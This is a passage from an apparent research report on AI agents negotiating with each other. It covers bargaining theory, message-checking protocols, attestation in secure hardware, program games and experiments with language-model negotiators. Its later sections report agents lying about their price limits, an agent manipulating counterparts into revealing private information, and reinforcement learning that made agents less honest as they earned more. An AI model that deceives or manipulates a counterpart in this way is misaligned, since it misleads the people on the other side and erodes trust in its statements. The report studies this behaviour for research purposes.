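This protocol helps with payment, because the system holds the buyer's money and confirms that the seller can deliver before it completes the sale. It doesn't remove doubts about preferences. It also can't verify the product's quality, and Cognizant notes that a rule based only on price may not represent quality or cancellation terms. With a joint design, A and B could agree on a price and still build something that harms one of them.

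### Rules for conceding and checks on messages

In the monotonic concession protocol, both agents make proposals at the same time. In each later round, an agent can repeat its proposal or improve it for the other side, but it can't withdraw a concession. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested a rule for who should concede. Each agent takes the amount it would lose by accepting the other's proposal and divides it by the amount it would lose if the talks failed. The agent with the lower ratio concedes. Suppose A asks for 90 of the 100 units and B asks for 70. Either agent would lose 60 units by accepting the other's proposal, but if the talks failed, A would lose 90 and B only 70. A's ratio is 0.67 and B's is 0.86, so A lowers its demand to just under 70, which is enough to make B's ratio the lower one. If they continue this way, they reach Nash's solution, which here is an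 even split. But each agent must know the other's payoffs to apply the rule, so an agent can still gain by lying about its own.

A platform can more easily check whether the agents follow the rules of the negotiation. Many agents from different companies exchange messages through Agent2Agent, a standard that Google announced in 2025 and that more than 150 organisations have adopted. It specifies how agents find each other and pass on tasks, but not how they negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, the August 2026 paper whose message format limits the agents' stated shares, proposes adding negotiation rules to the standard as an extension.

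*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes a format in which an offer contains the turn number, the share of each issue that the sender wants, and the deadline. An acceptance must identify the offer it accepts. A program between the two agents checks every message before passing it on. If an agent speaks out of turn or changes the deadline, the program returns the message with an explanation. If an agent asks for less than before, the program delivers the offer but marks it as a possible mistake. The program also logs the whole negotiation.

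Some of the rules need work. As written, the limit on shares applies to both agents' latest proposals combined. If A asked for 70% of an issue and B replied with a demand for 50%, the total would be 120%, and the program would have to block B's reply. That would rule out almost any counteroffer, so the limit presumably should apply to each proposal separately. Another rule requires an agent to give a reason if it lowers its own demand two turns in a row, which any agent does when it concedes gradually.

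With these repairs, the checks would establish whose turn it is, what share each agent has asked for and whether the deadline has passed, but B would learn nothing from them about what the plan would do.

The offer could also include a hash of the design, a short code computed from the design file that changes if anyone alters the file. The paper already uses hashes in its auction format, where each bidder first sends a hash of its bid and reveals the bid later, so that nobody can change a bid after seeing the others. Here, B could use the hash to confirm that the design A delivers is the one B tested, but the hash would not help B find a fault that was there from the start.

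### A mediator inside secure hardware

A mediator given both agents' real positions could look for a deal without revealing either position to the other side. A language model might do this if it ran in a sealed area of a processor, like the one Schnabl and colleagues used for their audits. Each developer would encrypt its position and send it to the model. The model could handle conditions that don't fit a price formula, such as an offer to pay for testing in return for hosting the system. If it found a deal, both developers would receive the terms. If not, they would learn only that it had found none, and the hardware would delete everything else.

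Before they send any secrets, both developers need to know that the sealed area is running the program they agreed on. *AI Identity* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a cryptographic proof that it is running specific, unmodified code in a secure environment. A developer can check this proof remotely. The proof can also cover a particular response. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a system in which the hardware signs a document containing a fingerprint of the safety program and a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. The user can then confirm that the response passed through that program, while the rest of the agent stays private.

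Attestation doesn't prove that the inputs are true. If A tells the mediator about its invented customer, the hardware can certify only that the agreed program received the number 40 and gave A 70 units. A has as much to gain from lying to the mediator as from lying to B, because its statement affects its share either way. Secrecy removes only the risk that B will remember A's true limit if the talks fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem holds even with a perfectly trustworthy mediator, so better hardware can't overcome it.

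The proof also doesn't show that the model is neutral. It identifies the model and its instructions, but the developers can't use these to predict everything the model will do, and a persuasive message from one agent might bias its decisions. The developers would also have to limit how often each side can use the mediator. If A could submit one position after another and learn each time whether a deal was possible, A could find B's limit to within one unit out of 100 after seven answers.

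Secure hardware helps more when the secret is a design that the other side needs to inspect. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, modelled an inventor who must show an idea to a buyer before the buyer will pay. A buyer who has seen the idea can use it for free, so the inventor shows nothing and there is no sale. In their solution, agents for both sides run inside secure hardware. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, the buyer's agent examines it, and they bargain by Nash's rule. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise it deletes the session, including whatever the buyer's agent learned.

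Suppose B has a design worth 100 units to A, and B could earn 40 units with it alone. If A can copy the design after seeing it, B keeps it hidden and earns 40. With the secure hardware, A pays 70 and both agents gain 30. A's agent can test the whole design before paying, which reduces A's doubts about its content to the extent that the tests can detect faults. B doesn't have to worry about being paid either. But the hardware can't ensure that B will maintain the design next year.

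The hardware itself might fail. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let p be the chance that any one provider's part in the theft comes to light, and C the penalty for each provider if that happens. By their formula, stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

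If p is 10%, the limit is about 0.11C when one provider can steal the secret alone, 1.1C when three must collude and 19C when ten must. With a penalty of $10 million, ten providers could protect a secret worth almost $190 million. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the formula treats the providers' chances of detection as independent. Many providers use chips from the same few manufacturers, so an attacker who found one flaw might be able to exploit it at all of them.

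An agent also has to react sensibly to an attestation. A language model can't sense what kind of machine it is running on, so it has to rely on what it reads. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models act as sellers of an invention and answer a buyer's questions about it. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the ten, scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

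| Evidence given to the seller's agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| A statement that it is in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| The same statement and a successful attestation check | 0.47 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation check | 0.09 |

On average, the models revealed much more when they read that they were in secure hardware, and a successful check added little. A failed check made all ten more cautious, but their reactions to a successful one varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than twice as much as it did without the check, while GPT-4o revealed 71% less. Bottazzi and Park didn't use real secure hardware, and the check was only a tool that returned "true" or "false", so caution was reasonable even after a successful check. A developer could avoid relying on the model's judgement by having ordinary code verify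 the attestation and give the agent the design only if the check succeeds.

### Programs that read each other

Attestation could also let an agent base its behaviour on the other agent's program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in 2004, using a model in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's code and then chooses an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

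Readable commitments could solve the prisoner's dilemma over reading offers, in which A and B both chose to read poorly and got 26 and 23 units, when they would have got 38 and 34 if both had read well. Suppose each submits a program that reads well if the other's program is identical and reads poorly otherwise. They then get 38 and 34. If A submitted any other program, B's program would read poorly and A could get at most 26, so A has no reason to change.

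Such a comparison is fragile because a single extra space makes two otherwise identical programs count as different. Programs have also struggled to analyse each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which this analysis was so unreliable that the most successful programs ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at it. In experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* has players write their strategies in plain language instead of code, for a model to interpret.

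It would be harder for A and B to read each other in full. Most of an AI agent's decisions depend on its model's weights, which competitors keep secret and which nobody can read like an ordinary program. The developers could instead put the most important rules in a short program around the model. For example, this program might release a payment on a fixed date or block any deal that gives A less than 50 units. B could then be sure of these rules, though it would still know little about A's preferences or design.

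Readable programs also don't determine who gets what. For any division of the 100 units, A and B could both submit programs that accept only that division. Neither could gain by changing its program alone, so there are many equilibria, as there were when the agents named their demands at the same time.

They can also end up with no deal. Suppose they are again choosing where to run their joint system, with 80 units for the agent that hosts it and 20 for the other, or 35 each if they use both clusters. A thinks B's program will probably give in if A's program insists unconditionally on A's cluster, and will otherwise insist on B's. A therefore does best to insist unconditionally. If B believes the same about A, both insist and both get nothing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a similar example, in which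 two assistants fail to schedule a meeting even though they can read each other's code.

### Renegotiating before a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to limit the damage from such clashes with a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. This is a change in how agents bargain that never leaves any of them worse off and sometimes makes at least one better off, whatever their original strategies.

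In the basic version, each agent wraps its original program in a renegotiation program. If both agents have renegotiation programs, these work out what the original programs would do. If the original programs would clash, each renegotiation program proposes an outcome that is better for both agents. If the proposals match, the agents carry out that outcome. Otherwise, they do what their original programs would have done. In the example, both could propose running the system on both clusters whenever they would otherwise get nothing, which would give each of them 35 units. A would not have to lower its original demand, so it would still get 80 units if B gave in.

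The proposals might not match, though, because A and B could each propose a lottery that favours its own cluster. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each agent name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on how the other agent chooses its set. A fixed rule then selects an outcome that appears in both sets.

Every efficient plan gives B at least 20 units, and B gets exactly 20 when the system runs on A's cluster. A can therefore safely include in its set any outcome that gives B exactly 20 units and A between 20 and 80. Including these outcomes gives B no reason to bargain harder, since B could get 20 units by giving in completely. B can likewise include any outcome that gives A exactly 20 units. The two sets overlap at the point where both agents get 20.

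DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent never expects to lose by including these outcomes. If both agents include them, each gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. A and B are then sure of 40 units in total, so a clash can destroy at most 60 of the 100.

They also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this, even if the agents repeat it many times. At 20 units each, each agent can still hope for 80, and an agent that thinks the other is about to give in may refuse anything less. A and B could reach 20 units each by building the shared system with a probability of four in seven and building nothing otherwise. Both would prefer to build it for certain, but nothing guarantees that they will agree to.

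This guarantee is worthless in the simplest bargain over 100 units. One efficient division gives A everything and B nothing, so B is guaranteed only the zero it would get without a deal. The guarantee matters when failing to agree would be worse than giving in completely. In the main example in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, two countries can divide a territory worth 100 units or fight a war in which each loses 50. Renegotiation would ensure that neither ended up worse off than if it had given the other the whole territory. A and B would be in a similar position if failed talks led to lawsuits or sabotage.

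The result depends on strong assumptions. Both agents must know what every outcome is worth to each of them, so the result does not cover uncertainty about preferences or the contents of a design. They must choose their programs independently, and each must be able to see that the other's program is binding. Each must also believe that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

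The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, is now re-examining some of these premises. One concern is that an agent may react to crude information about its counterpart and bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The Center also wants to rework the algorithm behind the guarantee. The current version offers its fallback to any agent with the right kind of renegotiation program, so an aggressive agent has little to lose by asking for more. The Center expects a conditional offer to solve this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

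Renegotiation could also encourage agents to take more risks, much as insurance can. Suppose A would demand 50 units if a clash meant getting nothing, but demands 60 because it expects to renegotiate. B would then have a reason not to renegotiate. B could require A to make the same demand whether or not B renegotiates, and could check this by reading A's program. But a program that always demands 60 would pass this test, even if A would have chosen 50 had it known that B wouldn't renegotiate. B could also make renegotiation conditional on what A would have chosen, but it would then have to know how A's developer would have designed A in different circumstances.

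A surrogate goal might be easier to verify. A's developer would train A to care about something that doesn't matter to the developer, so that B would threaten that instead of something valuable. If A gives in to these threats as often as it would to real ones, B loses no bargaining power, and carrying out a threat does much less harm. B would then need to check only A's goal, though current methods may not be good enough to do this for a language model.

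Ordinary contracts may be enough for some safe Pareto improvements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that someone, such as a court, can verify only afterwards. In one example, the players settle a dispute through a substitute game that changes each outcome's value to a player from v to 0.6v + 2. An outcome worth 0 becomes worth 2, and one worth 5 stays at 5, so the players gain from every outcome that was worth less than 5. Because the change doesn't affect which outcomes they prefer, they should play as they would have in the original game. Two developers could write such a contract without revealing their agents' code, if a court could later tell whether both had kept to it.

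### Will the agents reach an equilibrium?

The guarantee assumes that A and B commit independently. DiGiovanni's June 2026 model drops this assumption and lets the agents decide when to commit and what to find out first. Before bargaining starts, they can commit to some rules and leave others open, look at each other's commitments or refuse to look, and develop better ways to commit. Once both know which program the other has chosen, they state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. They then divide the surplus according to their demands if these are compatible, and otherwise each does what it said it would.

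An agent can weaken its bargaining position by reading the other agent's program. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and B can read A's program on a server before choosing its own. A might demand 80 units if B looks and 50 if it doesn't, because a B that looks will probably adapt to A's demand. But B thinks there is a probability r that A has committed to demanding 60 in either case. If B looks, it gets 40 units from an A that has committed to 60 and 20 from any other, or 20 + 20r on average. If B demands 50 without looking, it gets nothing from an A that has committed to 60 and 50 from any other, or 50(1 − r) on average. Not looking is better on average as long as r is below 3/7, or about 43%, so B may accept a large risk of getting nothing even though it could avoid that risk by reading A's program.

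B could instead write a program that demands 50 units but accepts less if the demands would clash. A would then have a reason to demand more from that program too. A renegotiation program should avoid this problem if it offers an improvement only to agents that don't raise their demands in response.

DiGiovanni therefore doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, and he considers this one of the most important starting points for a good theory of AI bargaining. Most results for other protocols do assume one. For example, Rubinstein's agents agree on the first offer because each correctly anticipates what the other will do, and Chatterjee and Samuelson's bidders must correctly anticipate how much the other side will shade its bids.

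Agents might reach an equilibrium by learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players who interact repeatedly eventually behave almost as they would in an equilibrium, if their initial beliefs don't rule out what happens. Agents that negotiate thousands of similar purchases might come close to this. Advanced agents might also predict each other by considering what they would do in the other's place.

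These arguments are weaker for a single large agreement. If B has only seen A bargain over small purchases, B has little evidence of how A will behave when they negotiate the design of a successor. Two rational agents could also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, especially if different developers trained them. An agent that refuses to look at the other's commitments loses the information that could correct its mistakes.

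Developers could reduce this problem by choosing rules under which an agent's best action doesn't depend on predicting the other agent. A fixed even split has this property, because each agent only has to compare its 50 units with its own fallback. That comparison is easy when the joint plan is certain to produce 100 units, but if B can't check what the plan contains, it won't know whether its half is worth 50.

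## Experiments on how fast AI agents agree and who gains

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, agents agree on the first offer. In the supply-chain experiment of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, language models almost always agreed, but usually after about two rejections.

### A supply contract with a known equilibrium

A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. They negotiate how many units the buyer orders and the total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller only knows that the two are equally likely. Unsold units are worthless, and the best order equals average demand. By the study's profit formula, that order creates an expected surplus of about $2,160 when demand averages 80 units and $960 when it averages 40.

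The agents take turns making offers, which can include messages, and get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds. Each agent is told both discount factors. In one version, both are 0.9 per round. The other versions lower the buyer's factor to 0.7 or 0.4, or the seller's to 0.4. The researchers tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and began by having every model negotiate with a copy of itself, 2,160 times in all.

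Perfectly rational agents would need 1.25 rounds on average to agree, but the language models took more than twice as many. A rational buyer that moves first reveals its demand through the size of its order, and the seller accepts. A rational seller that moves first makes an offer that only a buyer with strong demand accepts, so a buyer with weak demand refuses and makes a counteroffer.

| | Agreements | Rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting |
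|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

Agents with an agreement rate near 100% can still lose much of the surplus, because the rate ignores when they agree. Suppose A and B split 100 units evenly in the third round. If both have a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the deal is worth 81 units to them in total. If B's factor is 0.4 instead, A's half is worth 40.5 and B's only 8, so they have lost more than half of the surplus even though the negotiation counts as a success. In the experiment, agents lost only about one percentage point of the surplus to failed talks, but 29 to delay.

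The strongest models wrote the best contracts but took more rounds to do so, and after discounting they did no better than the weakest. Qwen3-Max secured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but took 3.75 rounds, which reduced its share to 50.8%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, from the weakest group, took 2.45 rounds and had 79.3% left after discounting, more than any other model.

Part of the delay came from the sellers' first offers. Sellers that moved first proposed an average of 60.5 units, halfway between the two levels of demand. An order of 60 wastes about $366 of surplus in either market, so the agents could gain by rejecting it and seeking a better one. Some models also used delay to get a better price. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did with the roles reversed, and it earned $931 instead of $680.

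The study treats its discount factors as a stress test, so the 66.2% does not estimate what companies would lose. A company that loses 10% a year by waiting would lose almost nothing from two extra rounds of a few seconds each, and the 95.4% is the better guide. The lower figure would matter if every round caused a real loss, for instance because a manager had to approve each offer, or if talks could collapse. If each rejection had carried a 10% chance that the platform would end the talks, and the agents had behaved as they did when both discount factors were 0.9, about a fifth of the negotiations would have failed.

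The models settled only slightly sooner when delay reduced their profit more. They averaged 4.02 rounds when their instructions didn't mention discounting, 3.39 when both discount factors were 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4, which meant the buyer lost 60% of its remaining profit with each extra round. Reasoning more before each move also helped GPT-5.2 settle sooner, without making its contracts significantly better or worse.

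### Patience, developers and the division

Greater patience brought a larger share, but the effect was much smaller than the theory predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer got 40% of the surplus instead of the predicted share of about 13%. With the factors reversed, it got 71% instead of about 91%. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than predicted, much as people did in the earlier laboratory test of Rubinstein's model.

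According to the study, four factors together explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounts for 90% of that 15%. The calculation leaves out the model's developer, although the buyer's share differed greatly between developers. Buyers got 40% on average when both agents ran on the same OpenAI model, 50% with Google's models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

These averages don't show which models bargain well, because each model negotiated with a copy of itself and any gain for one was a loss for the other. When Qwen3-Max played both sides, the buyer took 91% of the surplus, which could mean the model buys well or sells badly. The researchers therefore paired the three strongest models with each other, with each playing both buyer and seller.

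| Model | Share as buyer from its own copy | Share as buyer from other developers' models | Share as seller to other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max evidently sells badly. It tended to respond passively by adding a margin to its cost, whereas Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus. Gemini-3-Pro looked almost neutral against a copy of itself because both sides made the same aggressive demands.

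All 1,440 negotiations between different developers' models ended in agreement. This is some evidence against Torges's worry that such systems would learn incompatible rules and reject each other's offers. The evidence is limited because the agents could adjust the payment as finely as they liked and the same researchers wrote the instructions for both sides. A's and B's developers would each write their own instructions, perhaps with firm demands.

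The study also tested whether a company should state its true patience in the instructions, which both agents see. In Rubinstein's game, looking less patient can only reduce an agent's share. But when the company's true discount factor was 0.9 per round, five of the nine models did better as buyers if the instructions gave a lower one. GPT-5-mini gained an average of 234 units of profit when the stated factor was 0.7. As sellers, all nine did best when the instructions gave the true factor of 0.9, but when the true factor was 0.7, seven did better if the instructions gave 0.9. A developer that sets its agent's stated patience from the theory alone could therefore easily choose the wrong number.

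### Why the deal rate is a poor measure

In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one agent accepted a contract with an expected loss, although its instructions told it to refuse. Most of these agents were buyers who paid more than their expected revenue. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest models. Both agents had the formulas to calculate their profit, so they could have checked the offers but failed to do so properly.

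*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark meant to expose such failures. The agent under test negotiates a price with a simulated counterpart that has a secret limit, a level of urgency and a more or less aggressive stance. The agent's payoff doesn't shrink with time, but the counterpart can walk away. Thirteen agents each went through the same 1,800 negotiations. The strongest models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they won, how well they judged the counterpart and how reliably they followed the rules.

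The benchmark separates two things that a single score would mix:

average share of the surplus = agreement rate × average share when there is an agreement.

An agent that closes every worthwhile deal and gets 30% of the surplus averages less than one that closes nine in ten and gets 60% (30% versus 54%). The benchmark also includes cases in which no deal is worthwhile, such as a seller that needs at least $70 and a buyer that can pay at most $60. Any price would leave one of them worse off, so an agent that always agrees fails these cases.

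Because the researchers know the counterpart's private information, they can also test why an agent did badly. They repeat a negotiation after telling the agent how likely each type of counterpart is, given everything said so far, and again after telling it the actual type. If the first hint raises its earnings, the agent had drawn the wrong conclusions from the conversation. If the agent still earns much less than the best possible strategy would, even when it knows the type, it uses information poorly. These causes are hard to separate when two language models bargain, because a poor result may reflect a tough opponent.

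An older experiment shows how uneven a successful deal can be. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models negotiate a house sale with copies of themselves and compared them with people given the same task. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. When negotiators could exchange only numbers, people typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $228,000, o4-mini at $226,000, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000, which left the seller with none of the surplus.

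The models took between 4.8 and 5.6 turns and people took 5.1, so speed alone would not have revealed the problem. The experiment set no fixed penalty for waiting. In some versions, the instructions said one side was under time pressure or had a good alternative, but this had no consistent effect. In the version with messages and details of the house, for example, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller was supposed to be strong or weak.

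The strongest models in the supply-chain experiments wrote much better contracts, and GPT-5.2 got better terms than GPT-5-mini in both roles. These later results contradict Shah and colleagues' conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. Their four models are too old and too similar to support that general claim.

### Warm agents and ruthless agents

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition that varied the agents' instructions instead of their models (*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). In it, 286 people wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with each other 182,812 times. The tasks included employment contracts and leases, in which a responder can read terms such as the salary or rent before answering.

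In their summary of an earlier version, Shah and colleagues report that agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often. These agents also created more value in negotiations where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another. If a ruthless agent gets 60 units from each agreement but fails to agree in one negotiation out of four, it averages 45, less than a friendly agent that always settles for 50.

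The link between warmth and success may not be entirely causal, because people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The link also covers whether the agents agreed and how much value they created, but not how quickly they agreed. In the supply-chain experiment, removing the agents' messages lowered the agreement rate only from 98.9% to 96.4% and raised the average number of rounds from 2.98 to 3.15. The agents had only a quantity and a payment to settle, so friendly conversation could help less than it might in a negotiation over a whole employment contract.

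Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in the competition manipulated its counterparts into revealing private information. A high score can therefore reflect a weakness in the other side's model as well as skill at bargaining. Vaccaro concludes that what works against an AI agent differs from what works against a person.

### Trading real belongings

Anthropic's Project Deal was less controlled but involved real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting them or following a fixed protocol. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

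The same market ran three more times as an experiment. In two of the four runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In these mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

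People hardly noticed the difference between the deals the two models made. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Users may therefore be poor judges of whether their agent is losing to a stronger one.

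All the agents came from one developer. Nothing lost value while they negotiated, though another buyer might take the item. Unlike the agents in the supply-chain experiment, these agents had to rely on descriptions of things they couldn't inspect. But the participants rated the deals before exchanging the goods, so their ratings can't show whether the descriptions were accurate. The sellers were also colleagues of the buyers, which probably discouraged them from hiding faults.

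A follow-up with books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well an agent can judge the preferences of the person it represents. Each participant brought a book to give away, and an agent traded it after a chat of about five minutes. When asked which of two books its participant would prefer, the agent was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about their participants, which even a perfect bargaining protocol would not have fixed.

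Anthropic then repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions and found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Clubic reports that 201 employees took part and that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure that everyone went home with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but ruthlessness improved an agent's score by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.12 for using Opus instead of Haiku. The score came from Claude's own ranking of the books, so it partly measures how well an agent pursued a mistaken idea of what its participant wanted.

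Project Deal also found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. By contrast, *Agentic Interactions*, in which people wrote the instructions for their own buying and selling agents, found that who designed an agent often mattered more than the information or code that agents shared. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly.

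These findings may be compatible. Telling an agent to be tough mostly changes its tone, and in Project Deal, Claude's interviews shaped everyone's instructions in a similar way. An instruction that changes the agent's asking price, stated patience or bargaining method can have a much larger effect. Those instructions are probably the ones worth testing for A and B's developers.

### What nobody has tested yet

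None of these experiments gave each rejection a chance of ending the talks. The supply-chain negotiations could end without a deal only at the ten-round limit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* notes that a discount factor can also represent the risk of breakdown, but it treats the analogy as untested and suggests experiments that force some talks to end. An agent may react differently to a 10% chance of losing everything than to a formula that cuts its profit by a tenth.

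The theory's predictions about fallbacks also remain largely untested. Both the supply-chain experiment and TERMS-Bench set the agents' fallbacks to zero, so they can't show whether an agent treats 20 units it would receive if talks collapsed differently from 20 units it could get by leaving at any time. The supply-chain agents didn't have to guess how patient the other side was either, because their instructions included both discount factors.

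The largest gap in the evidence is on proposals that agents cannot fully verify. In the supply-chain experiment, the buyer had a secret, but the seller's profit depended only on the quantity and the payment, so both agents could calculate what every offer was worth to them. The 98.9% agreement rate therefore doesn't show how A and B would fare with a design that might contain a hidden data leak. Accepted contracts also took effect automatically, so no agent had to decide whether to trust a promise.

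An experiment could start with two agents dividing 100 units, using offers that both can read perfectly and a 10% risk that talks break down after each rejection. A second version could test Wolitzky's model by letting the proposer secretly claim more than 100 units and showing the responder only a noisy estimate of the claim. If language models still accepted almost every offer, they would agree much faster than Wolitzky's model predicts, and a proposer that noticed this could leave them at a loss.

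## Experiments on whether AI agents tell the truth in bargaining

The experiments on speed and division mostly measured deals and profits rather than whether agents lied. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) compared what agents told each other about their price limits with their actual limits.

### Lies about price limits

In this study, a buyer and a seller bargain over something cheap, such as a kilogram of rice or a can of tuna. In each round, both name a price and send a message. As soon as the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. If they haven't traded after six rounds, they get nothing. The buyer's ceiling is always above the seller's floor, so whenever a negotiation fails, they miss a trade that could have benefited both.

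Each agent knows its own limit. In some negotiations both agents also know the other's limit, in others only the seller or only the buyer does, and in the rest neither does. An agent that doesn't know the other's limit still knows the range that limit comes from. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself 320 times.

GPT-5.2, one of the five, also served as the judge. It read every conversation in which at least one agent lacked information, saw both true limits, and rated the agents on two scales.

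| Score | Honesty about one's own limit | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright | Ignores or questions everything |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages but is sceptical |
| 2 | Withholds information without misleading | Weighs claims critically |
| 3 | Is fairly transparent | Tends to trust |
| 4 | Helps the other side even at its own expense | Trusts even at its own expense |

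When one agent knew both limits and the other didn't, the informed agent's honesty score was close to 1 with every model. The uninformed agent was slightly trusting, with average credulity scores between 2.25 and 2.69, but still got the better deal.

| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty | Uninformed buyer's share of the surplus | Uninformed seller's share of the surplus |
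|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 1.23 | 58% | 64% |

Theory predicts the opposite, since an agent that knows both limits should be able to take most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think informed agents concede towards the uninformed side's extreme opening price. Suppose the seller of the rice has a floor of $1.50 and the buyer has a ceiling of $2.50. A seller that knows the ceiling has no reason to ask for more than $2.50. The buyer knows only that the floor lies between $1.20 and $2.10, so it can open at $1.20. If both then concede equally, they settle at $1.85, and the buyer gets 65% of the surplus.

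The paper reports this result carelessly. One sentence reverses the definitions of the conditions, and another attributes the damaging concessions to the uninformed side. But the prompts in the appendix and the payoff table both support the finding that the uninformed agent did better.

An agent can lie and still get a good deal. In one negotiation where neither agent knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a floor of $1.32 turned down $1.50 for a loaf of bread, saying this barely covered its costs. It later said it couldn't go below $2.30, sold at that price and got about three-quarters of the surplus. Across all negotiations of this kind, however, Opus sellers got 46% of the surplus. Most models were more sceptical when neither side knew the other's limit, with average credulity scores below 2.

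Comparing the models doesn't show whether lying gets an agent a larger share of the surplus. Each model bargained with itself and almost always reached a deal, so its average share had to be about half. Opus had the lowest average honesty score, 1.11, compared with about 1.36 for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, but its average share was also about half.

### Training agents to earn more

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, with no bonus for lying. They trained the model as a buyer or a seller against an untrained copy, using two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. The table covers the training condition, in which the agent knew both limits and its opponent didn't, and scales the surplus to 100 units.

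| Trained agent | Change in price | Change in its own payoff | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −45 | +34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −46 | +37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +35 | +31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +47 | +18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's ceiling. The untrained buyer earned 63 units on average before the seller was trained and lost 3 on average afterwards. The seller's earnings rose by much less than the buyer's fell, because the seller's deal rate dropped by 28 percentage points.

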